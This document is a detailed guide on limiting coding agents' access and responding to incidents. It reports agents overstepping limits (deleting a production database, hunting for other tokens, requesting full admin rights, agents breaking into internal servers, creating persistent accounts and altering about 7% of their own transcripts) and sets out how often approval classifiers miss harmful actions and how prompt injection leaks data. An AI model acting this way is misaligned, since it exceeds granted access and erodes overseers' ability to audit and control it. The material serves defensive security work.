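| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 0.1 |

A firm whose coding agent will take ten destructive actions next year would probably have the same clean record so far as a firm whose agent will take none. To show that deletions cost less than leaked secrets, the dentists' firm would have to establish that deletions happen at most about once every three years. That would take about 830,000 sessions without a deletion, or more than eight years' work.

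Even these bounds assume that sessions are independent and equally risky, conditions that O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* gives for the rule. Agents' sessions often don't meet them. Suppose the 3,000 sessions took place in 30 projects, and a project's set-up almost entirely determines whether an agent can do damage there. The firm has then in effect tested only 30 set-ups, a hundred times each, and the bound for a new project is nearer 10%. The risk also changes whenever the vendor updates the model or somebody adds a credential. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that more elaborate statistical bounds on agents' behaviour also rest on assumptions that audits don't test.

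Supervision also makes an agent's record harder to interpret. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that if a reviewer was rejecting the bad actions, a clean run is evidence about the reviewer rather than the agent. The paper examines a rule that promotes an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten clean trials can't exclude a failure rate of 26%, and they measure only the failures that occur with the reviewer present.

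According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, when a study finds no side effects, medical researchers ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them, and how many patients the study followed and for how long. Similarly, a firm that would learn of a deletion by its coding agent only from a customer complaint can't yet count last week's sessions as incident-free.

### Fewer errors or less access

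Suppose the firm's true rate is one production deletion every five years. The firm could switch to a model that makes half as many errors, or remove production access, including any stored tokens that would restore that access. Without it, the same mistakes would destroy only test data, which costs $2,000 to rebuild.

| Change | Expected loss per year | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $150,000 |
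| Half the errors | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| No production access | $400 | $2,000 |
| Both | $200 | $2,000 |

The firm doesn't know its true error rate, but whatever the rate is, halving it halves the expected loss, and removing access divides the loss by 75.

Removing access also costs money. If staff then spend five hours a week doing production jobs by hand, at $80 an hour, the firm pays $20,800 a year. The change pays for itself only if deletions would otherwise happen more than about once every seven years. If they are rarer, the remaining reason to remove access would be to prevent a loss the firm could not survive, and it could survive losing $150,000. Removing release credentials is easier to justify because the firm could not survive the tampered release. Leaked secrets are frequent but cost little each time, and halving their rate is well worth doing because it would save $27,000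 to $64,500 a year.

### What incident databases contain

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents depend mainly on the news. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD's supplier processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models pick out the events that involve harm or potential harm from AI. When an entry is added, a model writes its summary from three articles. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, which helps explain why its PocketOS entry still lists the backups as deleted.

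The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports and on human editors to check them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, compared with 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Database credits one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, roughly 60% of the database's total, so its coverage depends heavily on what one person finds.

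Neither total measures the amount of harm. The OECD's monitor can split one event into several entries if articles about it appear more than four days apart. It can also combine many leaks into one entry, such as *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub*, which covers GitGuardian's whole annual report and its nearly 29 million secrets. Most of those secrets were in commits that don't credit an AI tool.

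Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass to get into a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the incident and disclose it. The report then has to reach the database and be accepted as within its scope. If half of the incidents reaching each stage passed it, one in 64 would appear in the database.

Non-disclosure is probably the main reason that incidents involving coding agents are missing from public records. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) studied 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. According to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), incident collections based on news reports favour novel or emotive stories and tend to miss technical ones. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*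 (2025) notes that AI developers keep fuller records, but that outsiders can't analyse them.

A rising count may reflect growing use, as with deletions, or just more press attention. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend estimating harm and use separately, and not reporting a trend when the evidence can't support one. The databases provide a minimum count, but Trout and colleagues say public databases rarely include costs.

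### How vendors build their surveys

Surveys can include incidents that never made the news, but the companies that pay for them often sell products to prevent such incidents. Teleport, which sells access control, questioned 205 security leaders and platform engineers for its *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026). Its main finding is that organisations whose AI has excessive access are 4.5 times as likely to have had an AI-related incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* gives the rates as 76% with excessive access and 17% without it.

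The 76% and 17% rates probably include suspected as well as confirmed incidents. In the whole survey, 35% of respondents had confirmed an incident and another 24% suspected one, 59% in total. About 70% said their AI had more access than a person in the same role. If those are the organisations with excessive access, the weighted average of the two rates is 58%, which is close to the 59% total and far from the 35% for confirmed incidents alone.

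Excessive access plausibly causes incidents, and the PocketOS and Amazon cases fit that explanation. But organisations that grant more access may also use more AI, which gives them more opportunities for an incident. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these two explanations.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 65% of respondents to one survey had experienced an incident involving an AI agent in the past year. In another of its surveys, the figure was 47%. The security company Token Security commissioned the first survey, which was conducted online and received 418 responses, according to TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance Survey 82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents*. The gap could come from differences in who answered or what they counted as an incident.

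Survey answers also depend on the respondent's rank. ASIS International's *From Data Theft Security Control Doubts* reports a survey in which 65% of top executives, but only 35% of staff, said their organisation had tools or processes for responding to leaks and prompt injection.

The dentists' firm couldn't use the 65% figure even if it were exact, because it is a share of organisations, not sessions. It would imply about one incident per 95,000 sessions if each organisation ran 100,000 sessions a year, but one per 950 if each ran 1,000. Without survey data on use, the firm can't tell which rate is closer.

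### A fair comparison with human developers

Some of the damage that agents do would have happened without them, because people also leak passwords and delete the wrong database. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. No public source provides the figures needed to test such a statement.

A fair comparison of agents and people would need them to have similar tasks and access. Teleport found that most organisations give AI more access than they would give a person for the same task, so an agent may cause more damage without being more careless. The comparison would also need a common unit, such as errors per task for deciding who should do a job, or total errors for budgeting.

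Agents and human developers would need equally close observation. Companies log agents' commands in detail, but a developer who quietly restores a deleted table may leave no trace. Kalra and Paddock faced the same problem with cars, citing an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported. They also note that the human death rate per mile falls if motorcycles are excluded. The choice of human benchmark is at least as important in coding, because a new recruit and a senior administrator make different mistakes.

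Agents and developers often share the work on a commit, so it is more practical for the firm to assign tasks at random and compare developers working with an agent to developers working without one.

A randomized trial could measure common errors such as leaked secrets within months, but not rare disasters. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. If the firm's developers wiped production data once in 200,000 tasks, its agents would need to complete 600,000 tasks without a wipe to show, with the same confidence, that they were no worse. A trial in a copy of the production system could count attempts to delete the wrong thing, which are more frequent than actual wipes and do no damage there. People and agents would both have to work under the conditions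 they would have in the real system.

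## Choosing what access to give and how to limit it

It helps to decide on a coding agent's access in a fixed order, because an early decision can make later ones unnecessary. If the agent has no credential for the production database, for example, nobody has to write a rule about when it may delete from it. The order is:

1. whether the task needs a credential at all
2. how narrow and short-lived the credential can be
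3. whether production is out of reach
4. which files and network addresses to allow
5. which actions a person must approve
6. how to undo each action

GitGuardian suggests a question that is useful at every step: "If the agent ignores every instruction, what can it still do?"

### Does the task need a credential?

Many coding tasks require access only to code. Suppose the dentists' software firm wants an agent to fix a calendar that shows appointments an hour late after the clocks change. The agent needs the calendar's source code, its tests and some invented appointments. It doesn't need the hosting token, and a developer can upload the finished change to GitHub.

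Removing a token from one settings file may leave copies elsewhere on the machine. It is safer to run the agent in a container, an isolated environment that starts with only the files someone puts in it. If a credential isn't in the container, the agent can't leak it or use it to delete data or publish a release, even if the agent makes a mistake or is hijacked. The agent can still damage the files it is working on, and it can leak the code if it has network access.

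Working without credentials is less convenient, because some bugs appear only with real data and a project that uses the company's private libraries may not build without a token. The restriction usually fails when a developer adds a token for one awkward task and leaves it there. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, of an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files and environment variables for other tokens.

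Some jobs don't need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cybersecurity agencies, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping the task. For example, an ordinary script can restart a test server every night. The script runs only the commands written in it, whereas an agent might delete the server because that is quicker.

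### Scope and lifetime

If a task needs a credential, the usual rule is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. An agent that investigates a slow database can work with a read-only login. The database will then reject any deletion the agent attempts, but the agent can still leak anything it reads.

Narrow scope is the main protection against destructive mistakes, while a short lifetime mostly limits the damage from theft and leaks. A token that expires after an hour is useless to somebody who finds it in a public repository a month later, but if its scope allows, an agent could still delete a database nine seconds after receiving the token.

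For programs that agents write, GitGuardian ranks the ways of logging in to other services, and the same ranking is a sensible guide for the agent's own access:

1. A cloud platform's built-in identity system, which recognises the program by where it is running, so nobody has to store a key.
2. OAuth, with short-lived tokens limited to what the program needs.
3. A secrets manager, which creates a temporary login on request.
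4. An ordinary key, one for each service, with the shortest reasonable lifetime.

Least privilege takes time to set up because somebody has to find out what access the job requires, and the first attempt is often too narrow. Tokens may also expire before a long task is finished. Some services don't offer a narrow enough scope. Railway's tokens, for example, permit deletion anywhere in the area they cover. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns of stale "allow" decisions, where a system checks permission once at the start and then keeps relying on the answer. If the organisation narrows the agent's access an hour later, the change has no effect until the next check. Checking permission on every request avoids this problem.

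An agent should not decide how much access it gets. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and the automatic reviewer blocked the attempt.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also recommends giving each agent its own identity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The organisation can then tell the agent's actions from the developer's in its logs, and can cut off the agent without locking out the developer.

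### Keys the agent never holds

An agent can use a service without ever seeing the key to it. In this arrangement, called a brokered credential, a separate program holds the key and makes the request:

1. The agent sends its request to the broker without the real key.
2. The broker, which runs outside the agent's sandbox, checks the request against any rules the organisation has set.
3. The broker adds the key and passes the request to the service.
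4. The service's answer goes back to the agent through the broker.

Vyskočil and colleagues built a broker of this kind, which they call a credential vault, into their Terok environment. The vault also protects the key that a coding agent needs to reach its model provider. They note that an attack in March 2026 on LiteLLM, a popular library for connecting to models, tried to steal such keys.

Because the agent never has the key, it can't leak the key in a commit, a log or a message to a stranger. But it can still request anything the key permits through the broker. A broker that held PocketOS's account-wide token and had no rules of its own would have passed on the deletion request. Keeping the key away from the agent therefore mainly reduces leaks and theft. To prevent destructive actions, the broker must also reject certain requests or hold them for human review.

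Somebody has to run the broker and keep its rules up to date, and some tools won't work through it. The broker is also a more valuable target than any one laptop, because it may hold the keys for every agent in the company.

Railway offers something similar through its own MCP server. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may manage, and the server issues short-lived tokens that are never stored on the user's disk. Abdelwahab's claim that the agent can't "go rogue" because it has a fixed set of tools is too strong, since an agent can use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

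### Keeping production out of reach

Separating production from testing works best when the two have different credentials and, where possible, different accounts at the hosting company. The agent receives only the test credential. If it sends the production database's identifier by mistake, the hosting company refuses the request, and the mistake wastes a few minutes. GitGuardian recommends that agents do development work with credentials that are "physically incapable of affecting production".

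This mainly protects against destructive mistakes. It also prevents leaks if the test system contains invented data, but many companies test with a copy of their customers' records, which are just as private as the originals. Other links between the systems can also defeat the separation. If the dentists' test system uses the same email service as the live one, an agent testing appointment reminders could send a thousand of them to real patients.

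A second environment costs money to run and takes time to keep similar to the first. Sometimes an agent is the quickest way to diagnose a fault that happens only in production. GitGuardian advises treating giving an agent access to production as a deliberate exception and recording it. Railway lets administrators restrict an environment so that other members can deploy to it but can't see its settings or logs. This doesn't restrict an agent using an administrator's login.

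Code that the agent writes will still reach production. A faulty script for reorganising a database does its damage when the company's own release system runs it, even though the agent never had access to the database. Terok deals with this by giving the agent a local copy of the repository, where it can save as many changes as it likes. A person then reviews the result before forwarding it to the real repository. This is less work than approving every step, but Vyskočil and colleagues admit that the review is not trivial, especially if the agent is hiding something.

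### Files and network addresses

An agent could leak any file it can read and destroy any file it can write to. For most tasks, it needs only a copy of one project, not the developer's home folder, shared drives or other projects. If the copy is disposable and the agent can't reach the original, deleting everything in the copy would do little harm.

Network limits work best when they permit a short list of addresses and block everything else. For the calendar task, the list might contain the model provider and the registry that supplies the project's packages. The list reduces leaks and also protects outsiders. In the security tests that reached real companies, a working network limit would have stopped the models from doing so.

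The NCSC advises always running agents in a sandbox, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Its guidance sets out four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no external network, with the model running locally. Few companies will choose the strictest level for everyday coding, because the best models run only on their vendors' servers.

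Anthropic's engineers call a sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. But a sandbox can also save time, since the agent doesn't need to ask permission for actions that can't do harm. In Anthropic's internal testing, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%.

Even a well-configured sandbox does not remove every risk. Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can still leak the data it can read, and that an agent with write access to the project can still alter the code. A permitted package library can supply a tampered package. The NCSC warns that an agent may find weaknesses in the sandbox itself, so it recommends several layers of isolation.

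Lists of forbidden commands are a weaker substitute, because an agent can usually get the same result with a different command. Vyskočil and colleagues consider them insecure whether or not the agent is malicious.

### Why people stop reading approvals

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate isn't necessarily a problem. But developers who see mostly harmless prompts learn to approve them without reading. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. Reading each prompt carefully takes a few seconds, and a developer may do it for weeks before this prevents any harm.

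To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

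Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who read the prompts least.

People may do better at work than in this study, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and didn't know the code well. But the study's commands were easier to recognise as dangerous than many real ones. At PocketOS, for example, a person would have seen a request to delete a volume with an unfamiliar identifier.

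Adding a human check to the automatic reviewer would have helped very little here. The automatic reviewer allowed only six commands that a tester refused, so adding the human check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. A human check might help more if people saw only a few prompts a week, each about something important.

There is some evidence that people look harder at bigger decisions. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Part of the difference may be that people sometimes reject a plan because they would prefer another design.

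It therefore makes sense to save human approval for actions that would be damaging and hard to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate's examples are system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records, and it says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Asking about every outgoing connection would bring back the fatigue, since an agent may download dozens of packages in an hour. A list of permitted addresses can cover these downloads, so that a person has to judge only new destinations.

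The request also has to show what the action will affect. A reviewer can't judge the effect of "Delete volume 3d2c", but will probably read "Delete the production database for 400 practices, last written to one minute ago". The program that displays the request should get those details from the hosting company, because the agent may repeat its own mistake when it describes the action.

Some organisations have a person watch the agent and intervene if necessary, which the NCSC calls "human-on-the-loop". This can work for a slow problem, such as a task drifting off course, but a person can't react fast enough to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

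### What stored approvals change

A stored approval covers situations that the person who gave it hasn't seen yet. Suppose a developer permanently allows the agent to run a project's tests, which are harmless at the time. If somebody later adds a malicious test file, the agent runs it without asking, because the command is the same.

Many stored approvals are also much broader than they look. As of June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same. It doesn't make clear whether those are percentages of all users or of users with rules, so either about a quarter or about half of users have in effect approved almost everything in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions also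 start with permission checks turned off.

These rules mean fewer interruptions, and a narrow one, such as permission to run a code formatter, does little harm. An organisation can reduce the risk by setting the rules centrally and regularly deleting old ones, which also removes any passwords saved in them. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest rules, but they stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

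### How well automatic approval works

In auto mode, a model called a classifier reviews the agent's actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use explanations to persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages either, so most planted instructions don't reach it. After the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval.

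When Anthropic first described auto mode, its classifier worked in two steps. A quick check flagged suspicious actions, and a slower check reconsidered those flags. The slower check cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, or about one in 250, but it raised the share of real overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

Later, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much less favourable outside test. The test used 128 versions of four server-administration tasks, such as cleaning up old branches or cancelling a job, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do.

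| What the classifier faced | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents at Anthropic | Not measured | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | Not measured | Anthropic |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured | Anthropic |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | Not measured | Anthropic |
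| Apollo's attacks, after strengthening | 7% | Not measured | Anthropic |
| 253 actions in the outside test | 81% | 19.8% | BestHub |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to overreach, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for cases like these could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

The gap between 17% and 81% has at least two causes. First, many unsafe actions in the outside test never reached the classifier, and BestHub's figures imply that these made up 51 of the 115 misses. They most likely bypassed it as file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review because version control can usually reverse them. Second, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check. The test's deliberately vague requests probably explain much of this, since whether "clean up the old branches" permits a particular deletion is a matter of judgement. The 17% and 81%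 figures both come from early versions of auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so neither measures the current product.

Vague requests cause misses in Anthropic's data too. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users can reduce such errors by naming what the agent may delete and what it must leave alone.

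Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference is consistent with the tester study, but users choose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may be doing different kinds of work.

Auto mode looks like an improvement for people who approve everything or have turned the checks off. Anthropic reports that its business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be because keener users are more likely to adopt it. For careful reviewers it may be a step backwards, as Anthropic's engineers concede, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences for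 coding agents also rely on a model's judgement. A credential's scope doesn't depend on that judgement, so it limits the damage when the classifier is wrong.

### Undoing a deletion

The last decision is how to reverse each action the agent may take. A saved copy in git can restore edited code, and a backup can restore a database. But nobody can recall a sent email or a package that strangers have already installed. The harder an action is to undo, the stronger the case for blocking it or requiring approval first.

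Railway's 48-hour delay shows how a hosting company can make a deletion reversible. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* explains the process:

1. Railway sets a deletion time 48 hours ahead and marks the volume as awaiting deletion.
2. It emails the administrators.
3. It waits for somebody to cancel.
4. If somebody cancels, it removes the mark and restores the volume.
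5. If nobody does, it destroys the data and removes the remaining records.

If the process fails partway through, Railway clears the deletion time and reports the error, so the data stays in place.

This system existed before the PocketOS incident, but a second path in the program deleted the volume immediately if the request didn't ask for a delay or didn't identify the user and the change. When Railway extended the delay to its API after the incident, it also began delaying the deletion of backups.

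The delay causes few problems in everyday use and doesn't slow the agent down. Railway has to store unwanted data for two more days, and a customer who needs to erase something at once, such as a file exposed by mistake, may have to wait.

A deletion delay helps only if somebody notices in time. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday, so a 48-hour delay would have run out on Sunday. A company whose administrators don't read email at weekends could notice too late, although customers usually complain sooner. The NCSC suggests running agents during office hours at first, which would also help. Even with a delay, the service may stop running in the meantime.

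The delay doesn't help if an agent deletes the records inside a database, because the volume still exists and Railway has no deletion to postpone. Customers should also ask their hosting company who can cut the delay short. Railway's process can accept an instruction that overrides the wait, and a delay gives little protection if the agent can remove it with its own credential.

### Why backups need separate credentials

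To recover deleted or altered records, the organisation needs a backup that the agent's credential can't delete. The accidental DataTalks.Club deletion also removed the automatic backups, and a thief with the same access could remove them on purpose.

The dentists' firm could keep its backups in an account at a second hosting company. Every night, a backup program would copy the live database there. The program would have permission only to read the database and add new copies, so it couldn't change the database or delete old backups. Only two senior employees could delete backups, and the firm would never store their login on a computer where an agent runs. Some storage services can also lock a copy for a set period, so that even an administrator can't delete it.

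The arrangement protects against destructive actions but slightly increases the risk of a leak, since it creates another copy of the patients' data to protect. It also costs money for storage and takes staff time. A backup can fail unnoticed for months, so somebody has to restore one regularly to check that it works. The firm also needs to keep several days of copies, because if an agent corrupts the appointments on Monday and nobody notices until Thursday, the most recent backup will contain the same errors.

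### Agents that read public text

The agent in the GitLost demonstration leaked private code because it could read strangers' text, access a private repository and post a public reply. An organisation should avoid giving one agent all three abilities, since removing any one of them prevents this kind of leak.

An agent can publish data by posting a comment, visiting a web address, uploading a file or adding a line to a public repository. Private data includes any credentials the agent can read. A project may therefore combine all three abilities without anyone intending it.

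The usual solution is to divide the work. Suppose the dentists' firm wants to sort public bug reports. One agent, which has no credentials, reads each report and can output only "fault", "question" or "suggestion". An ordinary script applies the label. If a report contains a planted instruction, the worst result is a wrong label. A developer can then pass genuine faults to a second agent that can see the private code.

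The division is less convenient for the firm because the first agent can't consult the code to write a helpful reply. It also fails if the first agent passes free text to the second, because a summary can include a planted instruction. An agent that reads strangers' text can cause harm without publishing anything if it can delete data or run commands, so the firm needs to remove those permissions too.

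Models now resist most injections, so it is reasonable to ask whether these limits are still necessary. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 attack scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With the permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its own automatic reviewer. OpenAI updated that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, and has since released newer models.

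Zero successes in 720 attempts is a strong result, but the attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and repeating a scenario adds less information than testing a new one. By the rule of three, if the 72 scenarios are independent, the success rate on a new scenario could still be as high as about 4%. Any stranger can write to a public repository and try again. If separating the abilities only makes the agent somewhat less convenient to use, it is worth doing for any agent that can see customers' data.

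### What official guidance recommends

Government advice specific to agents is recent and still mostly general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in August 2025 with a concept paper on "control overlays", sets of security measures chosen from its existing catalogue for a particular use. Digital Health Insights reports that the planned overlay for single agents would cover coding assistants.

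| Body | Date | Advice on access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | August 2025 onwards | An overlay for single agents, among others | Still a proposed use case in October 2026 |
| Six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | May 2026 | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad access | Published |
| The UK's NCSC | August 2026 | Decide how much autonomy the task needs, then match the controls to the risk | Interim, with formal guidance to follow |

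The agencies agree on most practical measures: minimum access, short-lived credentials, isolation, and human approval or oversight where the risk is high. They differ on how much an organisation should entrust to agents. The joint guidance of May 2026 limits agents to low-risk tasks. Taken literally, this would all but rule out using an agent on software that handles medical records. Three months later, the NCSC, which co-wrote that guidance, published advice for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy. It may have concluded that many organisations would do so anyway, and several incidents had happened in the meantime.

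The NCSC's August advice is also more specific. For example, it explains how a proxy can add credentials to requests so that the agent never sees them. It also warns that an agent may lose track of important limits when its program compresses a long session, so the user may need to repeat them. The joint guidance is broader but gives dozens of recommendations with little indication of which matter most. A small company could start with scope, separation and backups, which limit the damage even when the model makes a bad decision.

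NIST has made less progress. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* shows that by October 2026 the project had produced an annotated outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or scores applications. The project was recently renamed after an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". OWASP, which is not a government body, offers advice specifically for coding agents in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*.

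### Access for four common tasks

These are starting points for an organisation like the dentists' firm. Each is meant for an agent that runs in a sandbox and can connect only to the model provider and the addresses listed.

| Task | Credentials | Files and network | What a person approves | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | None | A copy of the project with invented data; the package library | The finished change, before merging | Discard the copy or reverse the merge |
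| Investigate a slow production database | A read-only login that expires the same day, held by a broker | Performance statistics, with no patient records; the broker only | The start of the session, and any fix | Nothing to undo, because the agent can't change the database |
| Sort public bug reports | None | The text of each report; no other addresses | Nothing routinely; a script accepts only labels from a fixed list | Change the label |
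| Prepare a software release | None; a separate CI job holds the release credential | A copy of the project; the package library | The exact version, before the CI job publishes it | Withdraw the version and publish a corrected one, though installed copies remain |

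## Responding to an incident

An organisation that has limited its agents' access still needs a plan for when something gets past the limits. A sensible order of response is:

1. Treat an odd alert, an outage or a warning from outside as a possible incident.
2. Stop the agent, and any other agents that share its credentials.
3. Copy its session record and the logs of the services it used.
4. Revoke every credential it could read, and test that each one has stopped working.
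5. Find and remove every copy of any leaked data.
6. Restore whatever it deleted or changed.
7. Tell the people and organisations affected.
8. Publish an account of what happened.

If an outsider may have copied a credential, revoking it comes before stopping the agent, because stopping the agent doesn't end the outsider's access. In the first few minutes, responders usually can't tell a mistake from a hijacking, and it is safer to assume a hijacking.

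### Noticing that something is wrong

Early signs of an incident often have an innocent explanation. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test and said the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. The scanning was easy to dismiss because hacking was the agents' task, but they were hacking OpenAI's own systems. By 4 July they had overloaded an internal server that supplied software packages, and the next day staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

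For an ordinary coding agent, signs of an incident include a login with a credential nobody gave it, a new public repository, and one account copying many repositories within minutes. People who install software can also check for attestations, which are signed records of where a release was built. After the Cline incident, a researcher quoted by The Hacker News advised watching for releases that suddenly lack them.

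Sometimes the first sign of an incident is a report from outside the organisation. Adnan Khan reported the weakness in Cline's release process on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) lists further attempts to reach Cline on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, which yielded only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes.

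Cline probably lost its credentials because of the delay. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) dates the attack to 28 January, nearly four weeks after the report. The evidence includes an issue that Bargury recovered from a public archive after it had disappeared from GitHub. Bargury thinks the attacker learned the method from a copy of Cline's repository that Khan had used for testing and left public, so Cline's silence may not have been the only cause.

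Warnings about leaks often go unanswered. SecurityWeek reports that when the security company Wiz told AI companies about leaked secrets, nearly half of its messages didn't arrive or got no response. An organisation can test its own address for security reports by writing to it from an outside account and timing the reply.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

A good way to stop an agent is to cut its machine off from the network, suspend it and copy its disk, which helps preserve the session record. OpenAI did something similar on 5 July, when it took the package server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Deleting the container or CI runner where the agent is working is often quicker, but it is a worse option because it can destroy the record. If an agent is deleting hundreds of files a second, however, it makes sense to switch the machine off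 and accept the loss of some evidence.

This conflict mostly disappears if, while the agent is working, another program copies its records to a separate system where the agent cannot change them. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

Organisations also need to test their tools for reading logs before an incident. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with Claude models, but the provider's safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack commands. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) warns against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material. Logs may also contain passwords,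 so sending them to an outside model can cause a second leak.

Restarting the agent too soon can undo this work. OpenAI blocked the routes its agents had used, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began escaping through a different flaw in the same server software. Before a restart, someone should check what else the agent can reach from the same place.

### Revoking credentials and testing the result

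On 9 February Cline began replacing its publishing credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. It then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens. The exposed token still worked, but that page didn't list it.

The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials, and passed this on to Cline. On 11 February Cline replied that it had revoked all earlier tokens and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. The audit result was correct, but it couldn't show whether anyone still held a working token. On 17 February somebody used the exposed token to publish the unauthorised version. Cline then told Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully "rather than treating our rotation as complete".

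Cline now requires staff to test the credential itself or match its fingerprint, a short code that identifies a credential without revealing it. A simple test takes three steps:

1. Before revoking the credential, use it for a harmless request, such as asking the service which account it belongs to. The request should succeed.
2. Revoke the credential.
3. Repeat the request. The service should refuse it.

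The first step matters because a refusal by itself might only mean that the tester copied the token incorrectly. If the dentists' software firm had five similar tokens, the first step would also show whether the tester had the exposed one. A person should do the test without pasting the token into a coding agent's session.

Revoking a stolen credential may not remove access that somebody has already gained with it. During the June break-in at OpenAI, an agent used an administrator credential to create a permanent user account on the package server. That account could have remained after OpenAI revoked the credential, so responders need to look for every account and token created since the exposure began.

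Revoking a token can also interrupt the organisation's own service. If the dentists' appointment reminders depend on the exposed token, they will stop until someone installs a replacement. A short outage is usually better than leaving a thief with access. Before revoking the token, somebody should write down its identifier and scope, which takes a minute and makes it possible to search the logs for its use.

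### How long stolen credentials keep working

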